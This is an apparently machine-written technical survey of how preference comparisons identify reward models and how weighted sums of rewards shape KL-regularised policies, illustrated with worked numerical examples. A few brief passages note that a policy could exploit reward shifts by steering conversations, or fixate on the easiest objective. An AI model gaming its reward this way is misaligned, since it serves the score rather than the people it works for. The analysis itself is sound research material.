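# Identifiability of reward models and linear scalarisation in multi-objective alignment

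## Reward models, preference dimensions and the weighted sum

Multi-objective alignment trains a language model for several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers usually start by fitting a reward model for each quality. Each reward model is a function that gives any response a numerical score, typically learned from judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers then multiply each score by a weight, add the results, and train the language model to produce responses with a high total. However, different scoring functions can fit the same judgements equally well, and the total may favour different responses depending on which functions are used.

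*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods for training on several rewards generally add them together, and that weighting the terms is the common way to express priorities. Some of the terms may be simple rules, such as a check that a mathematical answer is correct. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the last reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used both rule-based rewards and learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety. A developer could instead collect one overall judgement per pair of responses and fit a single reward model. The usual objection, repeated in *LEMUR* (2026), is that a single score can conflate distinct criteria.

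### From comparisons to a reward model

Take one preference dimension, meaning one quality on which people compare responses, and let it be helpfulness. Raters see a prompt x with two responses y and y', and mark the more helpful one. They disagree with each other, so a model of their choices has to be a model of probabilities. Nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a score r(x, y), and that

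P(y preferred to y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Each additional unit of gap multiplies the odds by e, roughly 2.72.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood: they adjust its parameters until the choices the raters actually made are as probable as possible. For a pair in which raters preferred y, this means making the loss

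−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y'))

small on average over the dataset. If the model scores the preferred response 1 higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred response 1 lower, the loss is 1.31.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the fitted probabilities match the real frequencies wherever raters compare responses. If raters pick y over y' 73% of the time, the fitted gap between their scores is about 1. The size of a gap therefore reflects how reliably raters agree about a pair, and using it to measure how much more helpful one response is requires a further assumption. The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so it doesn't fix the zero point of the scores for any prompt.

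### From a reward to a policy

A policy, in this setting, is a language model regarded as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses to each prompt. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, normally the same model after it has learned to imitate good answers. The standard objective is to choose π so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation is over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same draws. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The coefficient β is the price of departure. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

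This problem has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and define

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), and π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x) makes π* a proper probability distribution. Substituting it into the objective and collecting terms, which Lambert does line by line, turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

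For several dimensions, k = 1, ..., K, the weighted sum takes the place of the single reward. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, write the optimum in an equivalent form:

π_w(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(Σ w_k r_k(x, y)/β).

To get the trained policy's probability for each response, the reference policy's probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's weighted total, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call this an exponential tilting of the base policy. A response that the reference policy never produces stays at zero however high its total. Training multiplies the odds between any two other responses by exp(difference in totals/β).

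So the policy depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. Some uses of a reward model need only the right order. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that this is enough for picking the best of several finished responses. Information about order alone is called ordinal, and information that also includes the relative sizes of the gaps is called cardinal. KL-regularised training uses cardinal information, even with only one reward.

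The formula depends on the weights and β only through the ratios w_k/β. Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β, so Zhou and colleagues can require the weights to sum to 1 without loss of generality, as long as β is free.

The closed-form formula describes the target of training. Its Z(x) term sums over every possible response, and there are far too many to add up, so reinforcement learning approaches the target by sampling. A training run may stop short of the target, and results derived from the formula hold for that run only to the extent that training succeeded.

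### Three responses to one prompt

To illustrate the formula, suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain with household chemicals. Response A gives full instructions without warnings, response B gives nearly complete instructions and warns against dangerous mixtures, and response C politely refuses. The reference policy assigns each response a probability of one third. Both weights and β are 1.

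| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | exp(sum) | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 24% |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 6.05 | 53% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 24% |

The exponentials add up to 11.49, and dividing each by that total gives the last column, whose entries sum to more than 100% only because of rounding. If the helpfulness scores are read as Bradley–Terry scores, raters judging helpfulness alone would choose A over C 73% of the time, but A over B only 52% of the time.

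The KL penalty keeps nearly half the trained policy's probability on A and C, even though B has by far the highest total. A policy that always answered B would have a reward of 1.8 and a penalty of log 3, about 1.10, for a net of 0.70. Staying at the uniform reference policy gives the plain average of the three totals, 1.27, with no penalty. The policy in the table has an average reward of 1.42 and a penalty of 0.08, for a net of 1.34, the highest of any policy. A smaller β would give B more probability.

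### Dominance, and what the sum adds to it

One response dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. A response is Pareto optimal if no available alternative dominates it. All three responses in the example are Pareto optimal. A is the most helpful, C is the most harmless, and B is more harmless than A and more helpful than C. A fourth response scoring 0.8 and 0.5 would not be Pareto optimal, because B scores higher on both dimensions.

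Dominance discards clearly inferior options and leaves the rest unranked. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, therefore let the rater declare two options incomparable, in addition to preferring either one or finding them equivalent. They treat this label as informative because it marks where the objectives conflict, whereas common practice is to discard such pairs.

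Linear scalarisation removes this incomparability by replacing the list of scores with the single number Σ w_k r_k, under which any two responses are either ordered or tied. In the example, B comes first, and A ties with C because the equal weights make one unit of helpfulness worth one unit of harmlessness. The weights set how much of one dimension makes up for a loss in another, and somebody has to choose them. Zhou and colleagues train a policy for each of many weightings to approximate the Pareto front, the set of all Pareto-optimal policies, and let users select from it.

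The same definitions apply to policies, using their average scores. The trained policy in the example averages about 0.71 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. It is not Pareto optimal on these two dimensions alone, because always answering B would average 0.9 on both. It is Pareto optimal when closeness to the reference policy counts as a third criterion, as it does in the training objective.

Adding rewards together can also set trade-offs implicitly. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains tool-using models on an alignment reward plus a format reward minus a length penalty, with no explicit weights. Because the alignment reward runs from 0 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 2, perfect formatting can offset a loss of two thirds of the alignment range. Explicit weights don't always control the trade-offs either. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than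 the others, the model often maximises that one whatever the weights.

### What the data determine

Someone reading a thermometer with evenly spaced marks but no numbers can tell that today is warmer than yesterday and that Tuesday's rise was twice Monday's, but not where freezing point lies or how many degrees each mark stands for. More readings would not help, because any temperature record fits many choices of zero and unit. Temperature is then identified only up to its zero and unit.

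Identifiability concerns how much unlimited data would determine. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines it for rewards. A source of data determines a reward up to a set of transformations when two rewards produce the same data if and only if one of those transformations turns the first into the second. The remaining ambiguity comes from the kind of data, so a larger sample of the same kind cannot remove it.

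According to Skalse and colleagues, this kind of ambiguity is harmless for a given application if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in that application. Similarly, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change which day of the week is warmest.

Sums are more sensitive to units. Suppose a swimmer picks the day with the highest total of air and water temperature. On Saturday the air is at 30 °C and the water at 15 °C, and on Sunday they are at 24 °C and 20 °C. The totals are 45 and 44, so he goes on Saturday. If his water thermometer reads in Fahrenheit, the same water temperatures are 59 and 68, the totals become 89 and 92, and he goes on Sunday. Both thermometers work correctly, but he added their readings without knowing whether they shared a unit.

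BeaverTails, a safety dataset that Zhou and colleagues use, has separate preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Neither kind of label records whether a given gain in helpfulness is worth a given loss of harmlessness. Determining how to weigh one against the other would require something beyond these labels, such as an assumption about units or a further kind of judgement.

### Whether to add at all

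The doubts so far have been about the numbers that go into the weighted sum. Whether to combine them with a weighted sum at all is a separate question, though people often confuse the two. Wang and colleagues first ask how to transform a single learned reward, then treat combining several as a separate problem.

Their example shows why the second doubt remains even when the first is settled. Each dimension has a reference response, a fixed answer whose reward on that dimension is set to zero. One candidate beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness. Another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The Bradley–Terry scores relative to the references are the log-odds: 2.20 and 2.20 for the first candidate, −0.20 and 4.60 for the second. Both pairs add up to 4.39, so training on the equally weighted sum favours neither candidate.

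Wang and colleagues object that anyone who wants responses to be good on both properties should prefer the first response, and that adding raw rewards lets strength on one property cancel weakness on another. A developer who is content to trade helpfulness for harmlessness at that rate has no reason to see the tie as a mistake. This is a disagreement about aims, and more comparisons would not resolve it because nothing in the example is uncertain.

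Developers also use rules other than the weighted sum. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) trains a safety classifier with a reward that multiplies four components, one of which is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong label therefore makes the whole reward zero, however good the formatting and explanation are, which no weighted sum of the four components would do.

Conversely, a developer who is sure that addition is the right rule still has no definite sum until the units of both rewards are fixed.

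## What comparisons reveal about a single reward model

In the most favourable case, raters choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the developer has unlimited labels, and a chain of comparisons links any two responses to the same prompt. The data then determine the reward model except for one constant per prompt.

To prove this, suppose that two reward models r and r' predict the same choices. Because σ is strictly increasing, equal probabilities mean equal gaps, so for every compared pair

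r'(x, y) − r'(x, y') = r(x, y) − r(x, y'), and hence r'(x, y) − r(x, y) = r'(x, y') − r(x, y').

The two models differ by the same amount on both responses in each comparison, so they differ by the same amount along the whole chain, and r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c(x) is a prompt-dependent shift. Conversely, a short proposition in the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that any c(x) cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's.

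For the blocked-drain prompt, suppose raters judging helpfulness choose A over B 52.5% of the time, B over C 71.1% and A over C 73.1%. The log-odds of these frequencies are 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0. Scores of 1, 0.9 and 0 for A, B and C fit exactly, and so do 6, 5.9 and 5. Scores of 2, 1.8 and 0 don't fit, because they predict that raters choose A over C 88% of the time.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) and *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) both describe the score as unique up to a constant shift. If raters only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own constant, so a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another doesn't show that the first response is better. Comparing responses to different prompts, an alternative studied in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language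 Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), would fix these constants relative to one another.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, recover the reward gap as σ⁻¹(P), where P is the frequency with which raters choose y over y', and set out conditions under which this is valid. Every comparison must have some chance of entering the data, and the people who judge one kind of comparison must not differ systematically from those who judge another. The condition on raters fails easily when people rate answers to their own prompts. In one of the paper's examples, medical experts ask more specialised questions and also prefer answers full of jargon, so a model fitted to the pooled data may reward jargon in answers to non-experts, who don't share that preference.

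Wide gaps are also hard to measure. Mistaking a frequency of 50% for 51% changes the estimated gap by 0.04, but mistaking 98% for 99% changes it by 0.70. The same effect appears as a factor of 1/(p(1 − p)) in the error bound that Sun and colleagues prove for neural reward models. They conclude that raters should compare responses fairly close in reward.

### The scale measures agreement

In the drain example, doubling the scores made the fit worse because the data fixed the scale of the scores, but only relative to how much the raters agreed.

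Let u(x, y) be the quality the developer cares about, in units that matter to the developer, and suppose raters on dimension k choose y over y' with probability σ(a_k Δu), where Δu = u(x, y) − u(x, y'). The fitted reward model is then r_k = a_k u + c_k(x). The data determine the product a_k u, but more data can't separate a_k from u. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, mostly leave a factor like a_k out of their formula because scaling the reward has the same effect.

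The factor a_k comes from noise in the rater's judgement. The rater perceives each response's quality with some error and picks whichever seems better. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution with spread s, the choice probability is σ(Δu/s), as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows, so a_k = 1/s. Doubling both the qualities and the spread therefore leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves the same for Gaussian noise, and for this reason supplements the comparisons with judgements against fixed anchors.

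These factors can vary a great deal. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalysed an experiment in which the experimenter set the true gap. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, each time picking the one closer to a target angle. The slope linking choices to the true gap ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another. At a gap of one step, these slopes correspond to choosing correctly 61% and 94% of the time, so separate Bradley–Terry fits would assign the same physical difference values of 0.45 and 2.70. The task was perceptual and had a right answer, so the spread among people judging chatbot responses could be smaller or larger.

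Preference dimensions can differ in the same way. Suppose raters agree 95% of the time about which of two responses follows a requested format, because the format is easy to see, and 60% of the time about which is more honest. The fitted gaps are 2.94 and 0.41. The format gap is seven times as large, though the developer may care far more about honesty. A large scale reflects how consistently raters chose, not how much the dimension matters, but it still carries over into any sum of the two reward models.

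The scale can even come from the way a developer assembles the dataset. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if preferred responses come from one distribution p₊ and rejected responses come independently from another, p₋, the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, with

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)).

A response that is four times as common among the winners as among the losers scores log 4, about 1.39. If a developer takes the winners from a strong language model and the losers from a weak one, differences in reward between responses therefore measure how the two models differ, even if no rater judged the responses.

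### Order without gaps

Suppose two hypotheses about B in the drain prompt both put A at 1 and C at 0. One puts B at 0.9, nearly as helpful as A, and the other puts it at 0.1, hardly better than the refusal. Under Bradley–Terry, raters choose A over B with probability σ(0.1) = 0.525 if B is at 0.9, and σ(0.9) = 0.711 if it is at 0.1. A hundred labels on that pair would normally be enough to decide between the hypotheses, since the expected frequencies are nearly four standard errors apart. The inference depends on how often raters choose A, and on the logistic noise model being right.

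If raters never make mistakes, they always choose A over B and B over C under both hypotheses, so we can infer only the ranking A, B, C. Skalse and colleagues point out that, paradoxically, noisy comparisons are less ambiguous than perfect ones, because the rate of mistakes shows how close two options are.

Developers sometimes discard the frequencies. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many prominent projects reduce several raters' judgements to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. A 52.5% majority and a 71.1% majority then become the same label. The idealised pipeline in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* has no frequencies either, because it uses only an oracle that picks the best of N responses.

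If A always beats B, widening the gap between their scores always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, so a sufficiently flexible model has no best finite gap. The fitted gap then depends on when training stops and how strongly the developer penalises large scores.

Suppose the developer has the frequencies but doesn't know the noise distribution. The link function, which turns a gap into a choice probability, could then be any increasing curve, not just σ. From the frequencies of 52.5%, 71.1% and 73.1%, the developer can still infer that A and B are closer together than B and C, so B lies above 0.5, but nothing more. For example, if B is at 0.6, the gaps are 0.4, 0.6 and 1, and an increasing curve can pass through the three frequencies at those gaps. That curve fits as well as σ does with B at 0.9.

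More responses narrow this down. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that sufficiently rich comparisons recover the reward up to a prompt-dependent shift and a single positive scale, whatever the link function. The argument rests on the fact that gaps add up. Suppose two reward models both fit, and let m be the increasing function that converts gaps in one into gaps in the other. Whenever raters compare three responses whose successive gaps are u and v,

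m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

If such triples exist across the whole range of gaps and v can be arbitrarily small, the only increasing solutions are m(t) = at with a > 0. With only three responses, the equation constrains m at too few points, which is why B could move.

*Sign-SZPO* (2025) calls recovering the true reward under an unknown link function difficult, if not impossible, and estimates only which of two options has the higher reward. Kallus's theorem suggests that more can be recovered when comparisons are rich, although it also leaves the reward's scale undetermined. He doesn't need the scale because he fixes how far the trained policy may move from the reference policy on average and lets β adjust.

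His theorem assumes that one link function holds for every prompt and every pair, so it does not allow for pairs that are unusually hard to judge.

### Differences that raters miss

Xing allows the noise to vary from pair to pair. In his model the log-odds of choosing one response over another are

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in reward that a rater would find after full deliberation, β ≥ 0 is the attention the pair receives, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the response shown first. Raters may split evenly over two responses because the responses are equally good. They may also split evenly because one contains a serious error that few people notice. Bradley–Terry reports a gap near zero in both cases.

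If attention can vary between pairs, a score of 0.1 for B fits the data again. Attention values of 1/9 for A against B, 9 for B against C and 1 for A against C reproduce the log-odds of 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0 exactly. With suitable attention values, so does any other set of scores that ranks A above B and B above C. If the defaults can vary as well, every set of scores fits, including one that puts C first. A larger network or more labels of the same kind would not help, because the likelihood is the same for all these sets of scores.

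The result is this strong because Xing places no restriction on how attention and defaults vary. A developer who could justify a restriction would recover more, but the justification would have to come from something other than the comparisons.

Establishing even the direction of a preference can take many labels. Xing derives a lower bound on the number required, assuming that attention is known and there is no default. If two candidates seem equally likely to be better, deciding between them with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 labels when the product βΔ is 1 and at least 325 when it is 0.1.

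Measurements other than choices could separate attention from reward. In the experiment with rotated bars, the response time on each trial gave 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, compared with 0.0001 bits from the choice. When people looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, the log-odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, about the same increase as for one step of real difference. People may look longer at what they are already inclined to choose, so this doesn't show that gaze causes the choice.

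### Missing links and cycles

The proof at the start of this section used a chain of comparisons. If raters compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the pairs, no chain connects the pairs, and each has its own free constant. The scores of A and C are then incomparable, even though both answer the same prompt. As *ResponseRank* (2025) notes, the classical requirement is stricter with finite data. The comparison graph must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any response to any other.

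Sun and colleagues observe that preference datasets for language models typically contain about N/2 comparisons for N responses, with each response compared once, so no comparisons link one pair to another. A neural reward model can still score all the responses on one scale because it computes scores from features they share. It then relies on assumptions about similarity in place of the missing comparisons, and these assumptions are weakest where features tend to occur together. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, complete answers are seldom short, so the data contain little about what raters think of answers that are both.

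Even a fully linked set of comparisons may fit no reward. Xing states that a Bradley–Terry score exists if and only if the log-odds of each response over the next add up to zero around every closed loop of responses. In the drain example, the log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and −1.0 for C over A, which add up to zero.

Suppose instead that the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but raters notice the difference between B and C much more readily than the other two differences. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C. Every majority is correct, but the log-odds around the loop add up to 2.0. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C 0. This fit ranks B above A, although A is the best response and most raters prefer it to B.

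Pukdee and colleagues explain that in such cases the fit finds the Bradley–Terry model whose choice probabilities are closest on average to the real ones, measured by KL divergence. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the scores depend partly on which comparisons the developer collected.

Xing also looked for this kind of misfit in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous chatbots. The data cover old models such as Claude 2.1 and early versions of GPT-4, but the test concerns how people vote. Among 15,001 decisive votes on 32 chatbots, the part of the log-odds that no score can represent made up 4.2% of the total (measured as a weighted sum of squares). Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. These votes therefore deviate from the Bradley–Terry model,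 but the best-fitting score lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to p = 0.06. The votes also pool many prompts and people, so the loops may come from aggregation rather than attention.

### Raters who want different things

When raters disagree because they value different things, a single reward model has to combine their preferences. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a separate, unconstrained score for each response, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the average probability of being preferred to a response drawn at random from the comparison pool.

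The rule explains the reversal above. Against the other two responses, A wins 60% of the time on average, while B wins 64% because it beats C by a wide margin. The rule also makes the ranking depend on which responses are in the pool. If the pool contains two near-identical versions of A, two of B and one of C, comparisons with C become rarer and the fit puts A first again, even though raters' opinions haven't changed. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win, which puts A first in this case but discards the size of every majority.

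A developer may want the average of the raters' utilities instead of a ranking by wins. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use an example with two groups of users to show that the standard Bradley–Terry fit can get the sign of this average wrong. In one version, 70% of users value a response at 1 relative to an alternative and the other 30% value it at −3. The average is −0.2, so the alternative is better. But users choose the response with probability 0.7σ(1) + 0.3σ(−3) = 0.526, so Bradley–Terry gives it a positive score of 0.10. The score stays positive however intensely the minority dislikes the response.

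A population in which everyone values the response at 0.10 would produce the same frequency. Its average utility is positive while the other population's is negative, so no method could determine from this frequency alone which option has the higher average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) therefore describes the single fitted utility as that of a "mythical" representative user.

Aouad and colleagues also show that when utilities are linear in a response's features and feature differences are Gaussian, the standard fit points in the direction of a weighted average of users' utilities. Each user's weight is the average variance of that user's choices. This variance is 0.20 at a utility gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3, so users with the strongest preferences get the least weight.

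The sign estimator finds the reward whose ordering agrees with the most labels, ignoring the size of reward differences. It recovers the ranking by average utility if individual deviations from the average are symmetric. Each user who favours a response more than average then has a counterpart who favours it less by the same amount, so two responses with equal averages split the choices exactly 50–50, and otherwise the majority prefers the response with the higher average. For linear utilities, the method also recovers the direction of the average utility, but not its scale.

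This result depends on symmetry, which fails in the example with two groups of users. There, the sign estimator also picks the wrong response, because 52.6% of choices favour it. Aouad and colleagues tested the method on preferences from simulated personas without assuming symmetry. It reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% under the standard fit to 8%, though simulated users may not disagree in the ways that real ones do.

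### Rewards earned over several steps

So far each response has received one score, but an agent that books a trip or fixes a program takes many steps, and a reward model can score each of them. Skalse and colleagues analyse this setting as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, moves to a state s' and receives a reward R(s, a, s'). A trajectory is the full sequence of steps. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps after the first multiplied by γ^t for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

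Potential shaping plays a role here like that of the prompt-dependent shift. Choose any function Φ of the state, with value zero at states where the task has ended, and replace R by

R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel and leave only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This term is the same for every trajectory that starts at s₀. Skalse and colleagues let raters compare trajectories with different starting states, so in their results Φ must have the same value at every starting state. If raters only compared trajectories that answer the same prompt, that value could differ between prompts.

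They prove how much each kind of comparison determines, setting aside rewards for steps that can never occur.

| What raters compare | How they choose | What stays undetermined | Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory fragments of any length | With logistic noise of known size | Nothing | 3.8 |
| Whole trajectories | With logistic noise of known size | Potential shaping | 3.9 |
| Trajectory fragments of any length | Without error | At least the scale; at most any change that preserves order and keeps zero at zero | 3.10 |
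| Whole trajectories | Without error | At least potential shaping and the scale | 3.11 |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories | Without error | Potential shaping and the scale | 3.12 |

Complete recovery in the first case relies on strong assumptions. The set of fragments includes the empty fragment, whose return is zero, so comparing a single step with it fixes the zero point. Knowing the size of the noise fixes the scale. Skalse and colleagues stress that both results on noisy choices depend heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data.

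These ambiguities are harmless for a given purpose if any two rewards that would generate the same data also give the developer the same result. Potential shaping and positive scaling never change which policies are optimal, so choices between lotteries are enough to find an optimal policy. They aren't enough to find a KL-regularised policy with a fixed β, because that policy changes with the scale of the reward.

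Error-free comparisons of outcomes can fail to determine even the optimal policy. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with even odds of winning r_win or losing 10. A perfectly consistent rater prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, whether r_win is 11 or 9. But the gamble is worth 0.5 on average if r_win is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so the agent should take it only in the first case.

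Logistic noise would distinguish these cases in principle. But raters would mistakenly prefer safety to winning about 2 times in 100,000 when r_win is 11 and about 12 times in 100,000 when it is 9, a difference too small to detect in any realistic dataset. Asking people to compare the gamble with the safe action is far more practical, and corresponds to the lotteries in the table.

A different failure occurs when the agent can end an episode early. Knox and colleagues consider a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes each step worth +1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal for ever. If raters only compare segments of equal length, this addition raises both totals equally and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the data fit both reward functions equally well. The first result of Skalse and colleagues avoids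 this problem because it also uses comparisons between segments of different lengths.

Comparisons of single-step segments also cannot identify the discount factor γ. The first step's reward is never discounted, so raters' choices are the same for every γ, although γ often affects which long-run policy is best. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known applications to language models used segments of length one. This is harmless while each response is its own episode, but if the developer reuses the reward model over many steps, the comparisons don't determine which γ to use.

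Their alternative is to assume that people judge segments by regret, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best available ones, rather than by the reward collected. Under this assumption, unlimited comparisons determine the set of optimal policies, with or without noise and even when γ is unknown. In a grid-based delivery game, the regret model also predicted people's actual preferences better than the usual model did. However, it requires raters to recognise a good decision even when its outcome was unlucky, which becomes less plausible as tasks exceed the raters' expertise.

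## How the remaining ambiguity changes the policy trained on a weighted sum

Even unlimited comparisons do not determine each reward model's prompt-dependent shift c_k(x) or its scale a_k, and without the frequencies of raters' choices they may determine only a ranking. In the drain example, these unknowns affect the trained policy very differently. The weights and β are again 1, and the reference policy again gives each response a probability of one third.

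| Change to the scores | A (full instructions) | B (instructions with warnings) | C (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 53% | 24% |
| Add 5 to every helpfulness score | 24% | 53% | 24% |
| Multiply every helpfulness score by 3 | 34% | 62% | 5% |
| Replace B's 0.9 by 0.1 on both dimensions | 41% | 18% | 41% |

### Shifts cancel

Adding c_k(x) to each reward model raises the weighted sum by Σ w_k c_k(x), which is the same for every response to the prompt. In the formula for the optimal policy, the factor exp(Σ w_k c_k(x)/β) multiplies the numerator and every term of Z(x), so it cancels. In the drain example, adding 5 to every helpfulness score makes each exponential 148 times as large but doesn't change their shares of the total.

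Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a prompt-dependent shift, so equivalent rewards lead to the same KL-regularised policy. The converse also holds, for a fixed β and a reference policy that gives every response some probability. Taking logarithms in the formula for π* gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

so the policy determines the reward up to the last term, which is itself a prompt-dependent shift.

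They also prove that, under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for some policy π. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives this form. In the drain example, log Z is 1.34, so the totals of 1.0, 1.8 and 1.0 become −0.34, 0.46 and −0.34. Their training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses this result. Because the subtraction doesn't change choice probabilities, a developer can put β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the reward and fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

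Shifts are harmless only if the policy cannot influence the prompt. In a conversation, the prompt for the second answer contains the first answer. If training adds up the rewards for all the answers, the policy can increase that total by steering the conversation towards prompts with large shifts.

Potential shaping in the individual rewards doesn't change the optimal policy for their weighted sum. If each reward R_k contains an unknown term γΦ_k(s') − Φ_k(s), the weighted sum contains γΦ(s') − Φ(s) with Φ = Σ w_k Φ_k, which is also potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove that potential shaping doesn't change the optimal policy when training includes a bonus for entropy, meaning randomness in the choice of actions. The same holds for a KL penalty that applies at every step and has the same discount as the rewards, because subtracting that penalty is the same as adding an entropy bonus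 and a reward of β log π_ref for each action.

The dimensions must share a discount factor. Suppose the unknown term in one reward uses γ = 0.9 and the developer trains with γ = 0.99. Each step then leaves (0.9 − 0.99)Φ_k(s') uncancelled, which is a spurious reward of −0.9 whenever the agent enters a state with a potential of 10.

### Scales turn into weights

Leaving out the shifts, write r_k = a_k u_k. The exponent in the optimal policy becomes

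Σ w_k a_k u_k(x, y)/β.

With a single dimension, scaling the reward by 3 has the same effect as dividing β by 3. A developer who tunes β by looking at the results corrects for the scale without knowing it is there. With several dimensions, tuning β can correct for a factor that all the scales share, but not for the differences between them. The effective weight on dimension k is w_k a_k, of which the developer chose only w_k.

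Suppose the people who rated helpfulness were three times as consistent as in the original example, so that the same responses get helpfulness scores of 3, 2.7 and 0. The refusal's probability falls from 24% to 5%, although nobody's opinion of the responses has changed. Changing β can't restore the original policy, because A and C were equally likely at every β under the original scores, and A is now exp(2/β) times as likely as C. That is 7.4 times as likely at β = 1 and almost twice as likely at β = 3. Dividing the helpfulness weight by 3 would restore the original policy, but the developer would need to know the ratio of the two scales, which can't be determined from separate comparisons on each dimension.

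The scale may also vary with the prompt, if raters find some prompts easier to judge than others, and then no constant weight is right for every prompt. Suppose the helpfulness scale is 3 on the drain prompt and 1 on a second prompt whose three responses have the same underlying qualities. Dividing the helpfulness weight by 3 restores the probabilities of 24%, 53% and 24% on the drain prompt. On the second prompt it gives 19%, 45% and 37%, so the model refuses too often.

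The scale of each reward matters even when training uses only the order of the weighted totals. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes MO-ODPO, which samples two responses, labels the one with the higher weighted total as preferred, and applies DPO to the pair. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, it labels the refusal C as preferred to the full instructions A whenever w is below one half. Tripling the helpfulness scores lowers that threshold to one quarter. The paper explains that unless the rewards share a scale, the reward that varies most determines the label, so MO-ODPO rescales each reward using its minimum and maximum.

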